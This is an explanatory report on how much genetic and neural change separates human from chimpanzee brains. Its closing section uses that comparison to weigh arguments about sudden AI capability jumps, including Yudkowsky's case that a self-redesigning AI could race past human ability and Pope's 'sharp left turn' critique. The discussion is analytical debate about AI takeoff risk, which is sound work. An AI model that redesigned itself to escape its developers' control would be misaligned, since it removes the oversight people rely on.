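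| What the description includes | Letters or changes | Bits | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3 billion letters | 6 billion | 750 MB |
| Protected letters, Christmas and colleagues | 332 million letters | 664 million | 83 MB |
| Protected letters, Rands and colleagues | 253 million letters | 506 million | 63 MB |
| Protected letters identified one by one | 101 million letters | 202 million | 25 MB |
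| Brain's share, if half of the 253 million | 127 million letters | 253 million | 32 MB |
| Human regulatory changes in the developing brain | 10,000 changes | About 200,000 | 25 KB |

A middle estimate for the inherited brain design is therefore about 250 million bits. The range is 50 to 500 million bits, from a quarter of the smallest protected total to three quarters of the largest.

The human regulatory changes are about 0.08% of the middle estimate. The longest list of human changes, at 2.4 million bits, is 1% of the middle estimate and 5% of the lowest. The low end of the range for the human addition, 3,000 bits, would be a far smaller fraction, but it measures selected information, so it can't fairly be compared with the length of a DNA sequence.

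The weakest assumption is that each protected letter carries 2 bits, since other letters would often do the same job. If protected letters carried a tenth as much on average, the older design would be 25 million bits. The human regulatory changes would then be 0.8% of it, and the longest list would be about 10%. So the human addition is probably well under 1% of the design, but it could be 10% if the older part is small and the newer part large. Worden's comparison of speed limits also put the human share at a few per cent at most.

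### Rules instead of a wiring diagram

Nielsen's argument that a genome can't list the brain's connections applies even more strongly to a design of 250 million bits. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). His list is shorter than Nielsen's because it includes only the neuron at the far end of each connection. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes log₂ 100 billion, or about 37 bits, so 100 trillion connections would need 3.7 quadrillion bits. That is still over 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold, and about 15 million times the estimate for the brain's share.

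A small enough animal could in principle inherit a complete wiring diagram. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which pairs connect needs only 302², or about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold around 200 million. The worm's wiring is in fact largely the same from one individual to the next.

A human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Rules can be much shorter than the wiring they produce. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, so doubling the number of neurons requires no new instructions. This may be partly why the human cortex could expand without new layers. A plain grid can't do much, though. In real brains, molecules on the surface of neurons also steer connections, and the cortex seems to repeat a similar small circuit many times with local variations.

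Zador argues that these rules also give animals innate priors, which are structure or bias that the genome builds into a brain before it learns anything. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig very different burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design by watching.

#### Testing the idea with artificial networks

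In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short set of rules could give an artificial neural network a skill before it learns. They used a large network to do the task and a much smaller one as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates how strongly they should connect, so it can generate the large network without storing each connection.

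The team trained the large network for a short time, then trained the small one to reproduce the improved connections. The small network's imperfect copy became the starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds on handwritten digits, the small network could generate a large one that recognised most digits immediately.

| Task | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after ordinary training |
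|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% in each case. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for digits, the score fell to that level, so the skill depended on which neurons were connected and not just on the mix of strong and weak connections. Even at about 3,500-fold compression, a network with no practice played the video game BeamRider nearly as well as a trained one. A simulated running animal was harder. It ran well from the start at 4.9-fold compression but somewhat worse at higher compression.

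The photograph networks started with a higher score than networks with random connections, but then improved along the same curve rather than learning faster. Starting a clothing-recognition network with the compressed rules for digits slowed its learning slightly. However, rules from the photograph task did help with reading house numbers, and worked as well as copying the full network, which had 92 times as many parameters. A compact set of rules can therefore sometimes preserve information that is useful beyond the original task.

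The method also differs from evolution in that it writes what the large network learned back into its genome, whereas animals can't pass learned connections to their offspring through DNA. And it compresses far less than a brain would need. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, co-author Alexei Koulakov puts the gap between the genome and the cortex at about 400,000-fold. The experiments show that short rules can produce useful wiring, but not that real genomes do it this way.

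Later work extends the result to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops as the brain's do. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones on both tasks tested. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grew networks from a compact set of developmental rules, and these were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. Letting the connections change with use helped the networks adapt. The comparison with random wiring is rough because the two groups also had different ranges of connection strength.

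Rules of this kind help explain how a short patch could have a large effect. In the 322-fold digit network, 1,973 numbers determine 636,010 connection strengths and other settings, so each number influences at least 322 of them on average. A small change to the rules can alter the network almost everywhere. Most such changes would presumably make the network worse, which is one reason useful ones may be rare even when short.

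The rules are probably short because selection can discover and maintain only so many instructions, not because the genome lacks room for more. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so a longer genome is possible. Humans also don't seem to use most of the space they have, since selection protects only about a tenth of the genome.

### Kurzweil, Myers and the 50-megabyte brain

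In August 2010, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than it looks. Myers's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* quotes a press report of the calculation. According to that report, the genome holds 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million bytes. Half of those describe the brain, and Kurzweil took these 25 million bytes to be equivalent to a million lines of code. Edge's *One Half an Argument* puts the useful part of the genome at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes Kurzweil's conclusion that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

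PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called the premise utterly false. He argued that the genome is data and that the real program is development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that affects how cells multiply. Nobody could work out what it does from its sequence, so biologists had to run experiments on the proteins it interacts with.

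Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from DNA. He had argued only that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that a small amount of initial information can start a process that keeps adding more. He pointed out that the number of transistors in an Intel chip does not limit the complexity of the games and operating systems that run on it.

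The blog post *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) mostly sided with Myers, arguing that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language.

Kurzweil was wrong that removing repeated sequences could losslessly shrink the genome by about 94%. Each old copy of a repeated sequence has picked up its own mutations, and a lossless file must preserve them, so the savings can't be anywhere near that large. His 50 megabytes makes more sense as an estimate of the functional part of the genome, and it is fairly close to the 63 to 83 megabytes of protected letters. He guessed that half of this information is for the brain, and this report also relies on a guess for that share.

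Each of them was right about a different point. Myers was right that the genome doesn't limit how much information an adult brain contains, because an adult brain also contains what it has learned. His chip analogy makes the same point, since programmers supply the games from outside the chip. But interactions between cells don't make a description longer if they follow from the genome and the starting conditions. For example, a program of a few lines can completely describe a million digits of pi, even though the digits look random and take a lot of work to calculate.

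Chance events during growth add detail that the genome doesn't specify. Myers notes that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, has its own shape. But identical twins differ in these chance details and can both learn to talk, so the details can't be part of the design that a working brain requires. Kurzweil's argument is reasonable for that shared design, as long as it isn't taken to mean that a short description is easy to understand, since RHEB shows that one can be very hard to understand.

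#### Does the cell belong in the count?

A more serious objection is that DNA does nothing by itself. A cell must copy it into RNA, build proteins and respond to signals, and an embryo needs an egg and, in mammals, a womb. Measuring only the genome leaves out everything else that development requires.

The usual reply is that the genome also encodes the machinery. Genes produce the enzymes that copy DNA and the structures that build proteins, so the protected letters already include the instructions for them. In *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador uses Dolly the sheep to argue that the genome encodes almost everything an individual inherits. Scientists made Dolly by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into another sheep's egg, and she grew into a copy of the sheep that supplied the nucleus.

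That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The egg came from another sheep, so it already contained working sheep machinery. Dolly shows that the egg contributes little to the differences between two sheep, but not that a genome could produce a sheep without an egg. Every cell comes from an earlier cell, so a description of a human from scratch would have to include at least one cell, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

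Most of this extra length cancels out when we compare humans with chimpanzees, however. Hybrid cells can run both genomes in one nucleus, and in Whalen and colleagues' experiment, HAR sequences behaved nearly the same in human and chimpanzee cells. The machinery that reads DNA must therefore be very similar in the two species. Eggs could still carry some inherited differences outside their DNA, but biologists know of no way for eggs to pass on large amounts of such information reliably over thousands of generations. Counting the cell lengthens the older program but hardly changes the patch, so Myers's objection implies that an even larger share of the design was in place before the split.

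### Abilities older than the split

Most of the abilities that humans need for learning are also much older than the human branch. The best evidence comes from animals that show these abilities without training, which suggests that the abilities come from the inherited brain.

- **A sense of place.** The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains cells that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. In rats, a rough map appears the first time that pups about two and a half weeks old explore outside the nest. They inherit the ability to make maps but have to learn each new place.
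- **Attention to faces.** Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them the first time they do. As in humans, they must still learn which face belongs to whom. The human and monkey lineages separated long before the split from chimpanzees.
- **Learning from consequences.** Rats and many other animals learn which signals predict food or danger, and repeat actions that bring rewards. Some also learn by watching others.
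- **A flexible cortex.** Zador dates the basic organisation of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, to at least 100 million years ago, when the first placental mammals appeared. Its visual and auditory areas have similar wiring, so one general circuit seems to handle very different kinds of input.

Animals even more distantly related to humans have similar innate priors. *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes how newly hatched turtles head for the sea without being taught. Mice react defensively to a dark shape that grows overhead, as an approaching hawk would. These are fixed responses, not examples of learning, but they show that genomes in several vertebrate groups can build specific knowledge into a brain. Similar abilities can evolve more than once, so these animals didn't necessarily all inherit the same circuits.

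Zador concludes that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any basic neural principle that a mouse's brain lacks. A new ability could still emerge from old parts. For example, a rat can map a maze and learn where the food is, but unlike a human, it can't tell another rat how to get there.

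## Did the human branch add a new way of learning?

Apes, monkeys and rats can all learn from experience, and researchers disagree about what the human branch added. The difference may simply be more neurons, a longer period of learning, or more learning from other people. Or a recent mutation may have introduced a new mental operation that made grammar possible. More than one of these could be true, but they would probably involve different kinds of genetic change.

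### A larger primate brain

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares how brain weight increases with the number of neurons in different groups of mammals. Its neuron counts come from breaking up brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. In rodents, species with more neurons also have bigger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, and the brain is only 11 times as heavy. Primates can therefore fit more neurons into the same space. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion neurons, more than twice as many as the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent.

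By the primate rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain should have about 93 billion neurons. The average in four human brains was 86 billion. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives totals of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, and she suggests there that the large number of neurons in the human brain may be enough to explain human cognitive abilities.

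The human brain fits the primate rule less closely than these totals suggest. Its cortex has 16 billion neurons, about a third fewer than the predicted 25 billion. The total is still close to the prediction partly because the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons instead of the predicted 61 billion. The chimpanzee total is itself a prediction from the primate rule, not a count.

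Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that four brains give only a rough average, from 73 to 99 billion neurons. A study of five elderly women, using the same method, found an average of 67 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did that study, still defends the usual figure of 86 billion in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Even 67 billion would be more than twice the chimpanzee estimate, so the dispute casts more doubt on the exact rule than on the claim that humans have many more neurons.

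The increase in cortical neurons is less certain. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives an estimate of 8 billion for chimpanzees, while *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three human studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion. The human cortex could therefore have 1.3 to 2.6 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee cortex.

### How a few bits could triple a brain

A larger brain may need very few new genetic instructions. *From genes to folds* explains that the cortex's founder cells first multiply and only later produce neurons. Each extra round of division doubles the pool, so tripling it takes an average of log₂ 3, or about 1.6, extra rounds. If the cells divided once a day, the switch to making neurons would need to happen only about 38 hours later.

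Suppose the genome could set the number of rounds anywhere from 1 to 16. Choosing one setting would take 4 bits, but listing a substitution that changed the setting would take up to 33 bits.

There is some evidence for such a delay. Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues (2021), in *An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain*, compared organoids from humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Founder cells change shape as their divisions slow. According to *Evolution of the Neocortex Through RNA-Binding Proteins and Post-transcriptional Regulation*, this change takes several days in ape organoids and longer in human ones, which gives human cells more time to multiply. Switching on the gene *ZEB2* early made human cells change shape early, as ape cells do. Lancaster notes that the DNA near *ZEB2* contains several human-specific changes, but nobody has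 shown that they cause the delay.

Picco, García-Moreno and colleagues (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cortical Neurogenesis*, found that a larger founder pool doesn't necessarily produce more neurons, because the length of neuron production and the mix of progenitors also matter. For example, 500 founder cells that each lead to 200 neurons produce the same total as 1,000 that each lead to 100. The arithmetic shows that tripling a brain could take very little information, but not that evolution did it this way.

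A bigger brain also needs more food. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion or so that humans have gained since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would use about 360. She proposes that cooking made this possible by providing more energy in less feeding time. If so, the growth of the human brain depended partly on something people learned to do.

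### Is the number of neurons enough?

In Herculano-Houzel's own comparison, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons, yet nobody thinks gorillas are as far ahead of baboons as humans are of gorillas. She answers that neurons work in combination, so their benefits could grow much faster than their number, perhaps with a sudden gain past some threshold. That is possible, but nobody has an independent way to find the threshold.

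Studies within species give mixed results. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* cites evidence for a link between neuron numbers and performance in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but a study of laboratory mice found no such link. The paper describes the evidence as ambiguous even in primates. Herculano-Houzel warns that a pattern across species needn't hold among individuals of one species, so the mouse result doesn't refute her account.

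Lancaster reports that human neurons also branch more than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area examined, and puts the increase in spines at about fourfold per neuron. Together with the extra neurons, that adds roughly 14 trillion synapses to the cortex. *Progenitor diversity during formation of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the human neocortex is three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has only twice as many neurons. The extra branching and synapses could help explain the difference.

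#### Some areas grew more than others

*Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* (Wei, de Lange and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 30 humans and 29 chimpanzees. Part of the lower frontal lobe was four times as large in humans, while areas that control movement or process touch were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. Areas 44 and 45 on the left, which help people use language, may have grown even more. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* cites a study that found them 6.6 and 6.0 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees.

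Part of the human brain's uneven growth could continue an older trend rather than reflect a new design. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* found little human expansion in motor and visual areas, and these areas are also smaller in chimpanzees than in monkeys after accounting for overall brain size.

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and reasoning, depending on whether they measure its size or count its neurons. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that this region's share of the brain is 1.2 to 1.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. But Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016) found in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* that the region has about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Both results could be correct, because a region can grow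 by adding wiring without gaining a larger share of neurons.

#### Old connections that reach new places

In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025), Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues used scans to compare the brain wiring of 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques. They traced 18 bundles of nerve fibres that all three species have and measured how strongly each point on the cortex connected to each bundle. For every human point, they looked for the point with the most similar connections anywhere in the chimpanzee and macaque brains.

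Some human areas had no good match, especially in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and upper back of the brain. The arcuate fascicle, a bundle that runs between the frontal and temporal lobes, connected much more strongly to the middle of the human temporal lobe on both sides of the brain. The left area is often active in language tasks, but the right one has more to do with emotion, so language can't fully explain the stronger connections. Another bundle reached an area that people use to think about other people's beliefs.

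Chimpanzees had some arcuate connections in the lower frontal lobe, while macaques had almost none. Bryant and colleagues infer that the frontal connections grew first, in apes, and the temporal ones later, on the human branch. They argue that this sequence is evidence against a single event having produced all human abilities. An animal can also have such connections without having language. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* reports that the arcuate's link to part of area 45 is stronger in marmosets, which are small monkeys, than in macaques, though it is strongest in humans.

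All the chimpanzees in the study were female, and their scans were coarser than the human ones, which could hide weak connections. The team also traced only bundles that all three species share, so it couldn't have found an entirely new bundle. Still, the results make it hard to describe the human brain as an ape brain with every part enlarged equally.

### A longer time to learn

Human brains also develop slowly. Lancaster calls this bradychrony, or "slowed time", to distinguish it from neoteny, in which an adult keeps juvenile features. Human neurons do mature, but they take longer and end up more complex. People also have longer periods in which experience shapes their vision. A brain that develops more slowly could therefore learn from more experience before its connections stabilize.

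Human neurons transplanted into a rodent's brain still develop at their usual slow pace, which is some of the best evidence that the timing comes largely from the cells themselves. In another experiment, transplanted human neurons grew branches more slowly at first than transplanted chimpanzee neurons, but their branches eventually became more complex.

The cause of human neurons' slow maturation is less clear. Speeding up a change in how they produce energy makes them mature faster, and so does removing a chemical brake on some of their genes. But these experiments compared humans with mice, so the mechanisms may be common to all primates. Lancaster suspects that one general change could have slowed several stages of development, from the multiplication of founder cells to the growth of synapses. If so, a small genetic change could have given humans both more neurons and more time to learn.

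Time in the womb doesn't explain much of the difference. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* puts pregnancy at 38 weeks in humans and 35 in chimpanzees, but gorillas and orangutans take 37 weeks and have much smaller brains than humans. The bigger difference comes after birth, when human children depend on adults for many years. Chimpanzees have long childhoods too, often nursing for four or five years, so extra time would probably matter most to an animal that had a lot to learn from others.

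### Learning from other people

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested whether humans are especially good at learning from others. They gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. Social tasks included copying a solution and following someone's gaze.

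| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social | 74% | 36% | 33% |

If children were more intelligent in every way, they should have done better on both sets. The team concluded that humans have special social skills that develop early and let children learn what their group already knows. Each generation can then start with the discoveries of earlier ones, which would let human knowledge grow enormously without further genetic change. At least some of that growth must have happened without genetic change, since people with nearly the same genes have lived by hunting and by building computers.

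The comparison wasn't entirely fair. Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues objected that the children had a parent with them and interacted with their own species, while the apes faced a human. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins later argued more broadly that such studies often compare children raised in families with apes raised in institutions, and attribute the whole difference to species. The equal scores on physical tasks show that the apes weren't too nervous or uninterested to take part. But social tasks depend much more on understanding the human experimenter, so upbringing could still explain some of the gap on those tasks.

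The same tests also raise a problem for the neuron account. In 2012 Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than apes'. The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall, and chimpanzees beat macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use. Either the extra neurons made little difference, or the tests, designed around human skills, did not measure what apes do well.

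Recent experiments narrow the social gap. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and sooner, when their human partner hadn't seen where it was, so the bonobos apparently took account of what the partner knew. In 2026 Krupenye and Amalia Bastos reported that Kanzi, a bonobo trained to communicate with symbols, could keep track of imaginary juice as an experimenter pretended to pour it between cups. Both studies tested very few animals, all with unusual experience of people, so they show what an ape can do after a rich upbringing rather than what most apes do.

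Culture therefore explains why a small initial advantage could grow so large, but not where the advantage came from. The toddler tests can't separate an inherited skill from an early effect of culture, because two-year-olds have already spent their whole lives around other people.

### A new operation for grammar

Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues proposed a more sudden change in 2014. Their account centres on merge, an operation that joins two items into a unit that can itself become part of a larger unit. Merge can join "the" and "dog", add "chased" to make "chased the dog", and go on to build "the cat that chased the dog". Repeating merge produces an unlimited number of sentences.

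Worden quotes Bolhuis and colleagues, who describe the origin of language as "a single, rapid, emergent event". They date it to the last 200,000 years and think the change in the brain was relatively minor because it built on older systems.

Differences between humans and apes give the idea some support. According to Lancaster, trained apes can string several symbols together, but none has produced a sentence with one phrase embedded in another. There is also a logical argument for the idea, since an operation either can or can't take its own output as input, and it seems impossible to have half of that ability.

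But recursion can be useful in degrees. A speaker with little memory might manage one level of embedding, and a descendant with more memory might manage three. Simpler ways of combining meanings may have come first. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend found that wild bonobos combine calls so that one call can modify the meaning of another. This makes the gap between bonobo calls and human language look smaller, though it isn't recursion, because the bonobos didn't build larger and larger units.

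#### Worden's calculation

Worden rejects the proposal as too improbable. He supposes that merge required 24 bits of new brain design, which a person would have by chance with a probability of 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. He puts the population at about 10,000, which he rounds to 2¹³. The chance that someone in it had the design would then be 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. He argues that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for such an important ability.

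The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't justify the conclusion. Worden counts only one generation, with one chance per person. In 200,000 years there would be about 8,000 generations, so with new chances for each newborn, the design would arise about four times. It would then have to spread. With a 1% advantage, it would have about a 2% chance of spreading each time it arose, or about a 1 in 13 chance overall. With a 10% advantage, the overall chance would be roughly 1 in 2. Worden says that an account can safely be dismissed if it needs an event with a probability below one in a billion, and these probabilities are all far higher.

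The figure of 24 bits is also only an illustration, and it describes a fairly ordinary mutation. At the usual mutation rate, a particular single-letter change appears in about one newborn in 150 million, which corresponds to 27 bits. An event with a 24-bit probability is about nine times as likely as that change.

Worden's objection is much stronger if merge needed several new changes at once. Two particular letter changes would appear together in about one newborn in 20 million billion. But he assumes that all the necessary changes arose in the same person. The others could already have spread, by drift or for another reason, before the last one arose.

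So the calculation rules out a complex new circuit that appeared all at once, but not a small change to an old one. Whether a small change could produce merge depends on how brains work, which can't be determined from probability. Worden proposes that language evolved over as much as two million years by reusing older primate abilities, with sexual and social selection favouring people who used it to display their intelligence.

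A 2020 model by Bart de Boer and colleagues provides a better argument against a single mutation. Mutations with huge benefits are more likely to spread once they appear, but they are much rarer. In their model, the most likely route to language was a moderate number of mutations with moderate benefits. This makes a single step less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

### What genetics can tell apart

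None of these accounts gives an exact number of mutations, but each suggests what geneticists should look for.

| Account | Number of important changes | Where they should act |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | A few large ones or many small ones | Cell division in the early brain |
| Longer learning | Perhaps one, if a single mechanism sets the pace; otherwise many | The timing of neuron growth |
| Culture | Perhaps a few, with most later progress needing none | Attention to other people and willingness to copy them |
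| New operation | One, within the last 200,000 years | Circuits that combine words or ideas |

We can't tell which of these accounts is right from the total amount of genetic change. A list of about 200,000 bits of regulatory changes is more than large enough to include the changes that any of them requires, and most of the changes on it may have nothing to do with what makes human learning different.

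The best-tested genetic changes mostly affect neural progenitors, which favours the account based on more neurons, although *SRGAP2C* also supports slower maturation. But these changes aren't a fair sample, partly because progenitors are easier to study in an organoid than social learning is. Wei and colleagues found that, across the whole cortex, areas that had grown more in humans tended to have higher activity in genes near HARs. The correlation was 0.36, and 0.49 for genes especially active in the brain. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between areas, and it doesn't show that HARs caused the growth.

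Neanderthals could help distinguish between the accounts. Herculano-Houzel's chapter estimates that they had about as many neurons as living people, so they should have had similar abilities if neuron numbers were enough. Their lineage separated from ours long before 200,000 years ago. If merge came from a mutation more recent than that, they should have lacked it unless they acquired it by interbreeding. Researchers still dispute what Neanderthals could do, so the evidence doesn't show which account is right.

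The proposed recent mutation is easy to search for. If it changed a single letter of DNA and everyone now has it, it should be among the roughly 14,000 substitutions that separate living humans from Neanderthals and Denisovans. Weiss and colleagues have already tested these in neural progenitors, but the mutation might act only in mature neurons. It could also be a duplication or deletion, which their list leaves out. Even if a candidate were found, linking it to grammar would be hard, because grammar can't be tested in cultured neurons.

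## Does a small genetic step make human-level learning easy to build?

Some writers use the short genetic distance between chimpanzees and humans to argue that artificial intelligence could improve very suddenly. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The genetic step from ape to human was small.
2. That step caused the human gain in ability.
3. A change with a short description works by a simple mechanism.
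4. A simple mechanism is easy to find.
5. What was true of brains is also true of machines.

If all five are true, an AI system about as capable as a chimpanzee could be one modest discovery away from human-level learning, and the jump might come with little warning.

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly. Hanson was sceptical. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky called human brains "effectively discontinuous with chimpanzee brains", even though the species share about 95% of their genetic material. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he added that evolution had kept getting large gains from small changes to our ancestors' brains, with no sign that each gain took much longer than the last. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself ought to do much better, because evolution can't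 plan ahead. He expected such an AI either to stall or to race far past human ability.

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* uses the comparison more cautiously, asking why the usual reasons for expecting smooth progress in AI wouldn't also have ruled out the rise of humans over other animals. The question is fair because one example is enough to refute a claim that big jumps never happen, though it can't show that another jump is likely.

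### How much of the gain came from genes?

The genetic step was small compared with the brain design humans inherited. The regulatory changes active in the developing brain come to about 200,000 bits, probably well under 1% of that design. It is less clear that those changes produced the whole difference in ability between people and chimpanzees.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding attributes most of the visible difference between humans and chimpanzees to language and to technology that each generation improves. Early humans presumably had about the same capacity to learn as people today, but they had no science to learn. Vinding therefore places the great leap between early and modern humans, long after the split from chimpanzees. Vinding also argues that going from no science to some can happen only once. On this view, the comparison with chimpanzees leads people to greatly overestimate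 the chance that a single AI system will suddenly pull ahead of everyone else.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the speed of learning with the speed of evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI ability.) If a brain adjusts its connections twice a second, it makes about 1.6 billion adjustments in a 25-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even part of what they learned, knowledge built up far faster than genes could change.

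Pope sees no comparable untapped source of progress in AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a version of the same essay, points out that each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each used ten times as much, keeping everything the earlier models had learned would add only about 11%. AI systems have also had human writing to learn from since the start, so they don't have to wait for a culture to develop.

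Yudkowsky replied to the cultural objection in 2013 that culture needs a brain that can use it. He argued that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could send skills directly from one brain to another. That seems right, but it means that genes and culture produced the human gain jointly, and there is no sensible way to say how much of it is due to each.

Yudkowsky also suggested that humans may have barely begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, because AI systems could copy whole skills exactly. This is a good reason to expect fast progress in AI, but it is based on what computers can do, not on the chimpanzee genome. The cultural explanation therefore makes the comparison with chimpanzees weak evidence that a small change to one mind produces a sudden leap, though it does not rule one out.

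### More brain or a better algorithm?

The genetic step could have worked mainly by adding neurons. If so, the mechanism is simple, but AI developers already know about it and build larger networks whenever they can afford to.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains lies in better algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling an early hominin's brain had been enough to make a human, it should have happened much sooner. He adds that a more efficient brain could have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

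Food could explain both observations without a new algorithm. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a larger one may have been useful all along but too hard to feed until cooking, as Herculano-Houzel proposed, made it easier to get enough energy from food. The slow growth of the brain is therefore poor evidence for an algorithm that engineers have yet to discover.

### A better design or a better copy?

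Even if the human branch did add a new algorithm, the small genetic difference wouldn't show how hard it is to build a mind. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) makes a similar point about differences among people. Grace suggests that the sharpest humans may simply be better copies of the same design as the slowest, so the near-identity of their brains doesn't imply that AI would pass quickly from one level to the other.

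Her example is a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move. Repairing one with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone whose first home-made car goes two miles an hour could need two centuries of engineering to match the repaired car's speed.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard the brain was to design. AI also took a long time to cross the human range in some games. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from a rating of 1300, the level of a weak amateur, to 2800, that of a world champion.

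Progress within one system can be much faster. A reader commenting on Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, notes that between hours 15 and 40 of its training, a version of the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from the level of roughly the thousandth-best human player to better than the best. Those 25 hours came after decades of work on computers, algorithms and Go programs.

A chimpanzee brain is a working design, not a broken human one. In the comments under her post, Grace accepted that the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human probably reflects improvements in design. But a small difference between two working designs is still little evidence of how much effort either would take to create. The human genetic changes modified an existing ape brain, and no engineer has one to start from. An AI developer would have to build an equivalent of the ape brain, whose design is much longer than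 the list of human changes, or find another route to the same abilities.

A short list of genetic changes may still describe a complicated mechanism. The 200,000 bits record about 10,000 changes to gene regulation. One of them might be crucial to human learning, or thousands might each make a slight adjustment that works only alongside the others.

### Forty bits can take a trillion trials

Something with a short description can still be very hard to find. Suppose a learning algorithm depends on 40 yes-or-no design choices, only one combination works, and near misses perform no better than complete failures. Writing down the right combination takes only 40 bits, or five bytes, but finding it by blind trial could take 2^40 attempts (about 1.1 trillion), or 3 billion years at one attempt a day.

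The search is much easier if parts of the answer help by themselves. A designer can then find one part, keep it and move on to the next. If k bits divide into m equal parts that each improve performance separately, the search needs at most m × 2^(k/m) trials:

| Parts that help separately | Bits in each part | Most trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 10 | 4,096 |
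| 10 | 4 | 160 |
| 40 | 1 | 80 |

The answer is equally long in every row, yet the cost of finding it varies by a factor of more than 10 billion.

The human changes must have spread in small pieces, most of them useful or at least harmless when they appeared, because there were too many for a blind search to find all at once. With 10,000 individuals in each of 260,000 generations, the human branch had about 2.6 billion individuals, enough to search roughly 31 bits blindly. A population ten times as large would add only about three bits.

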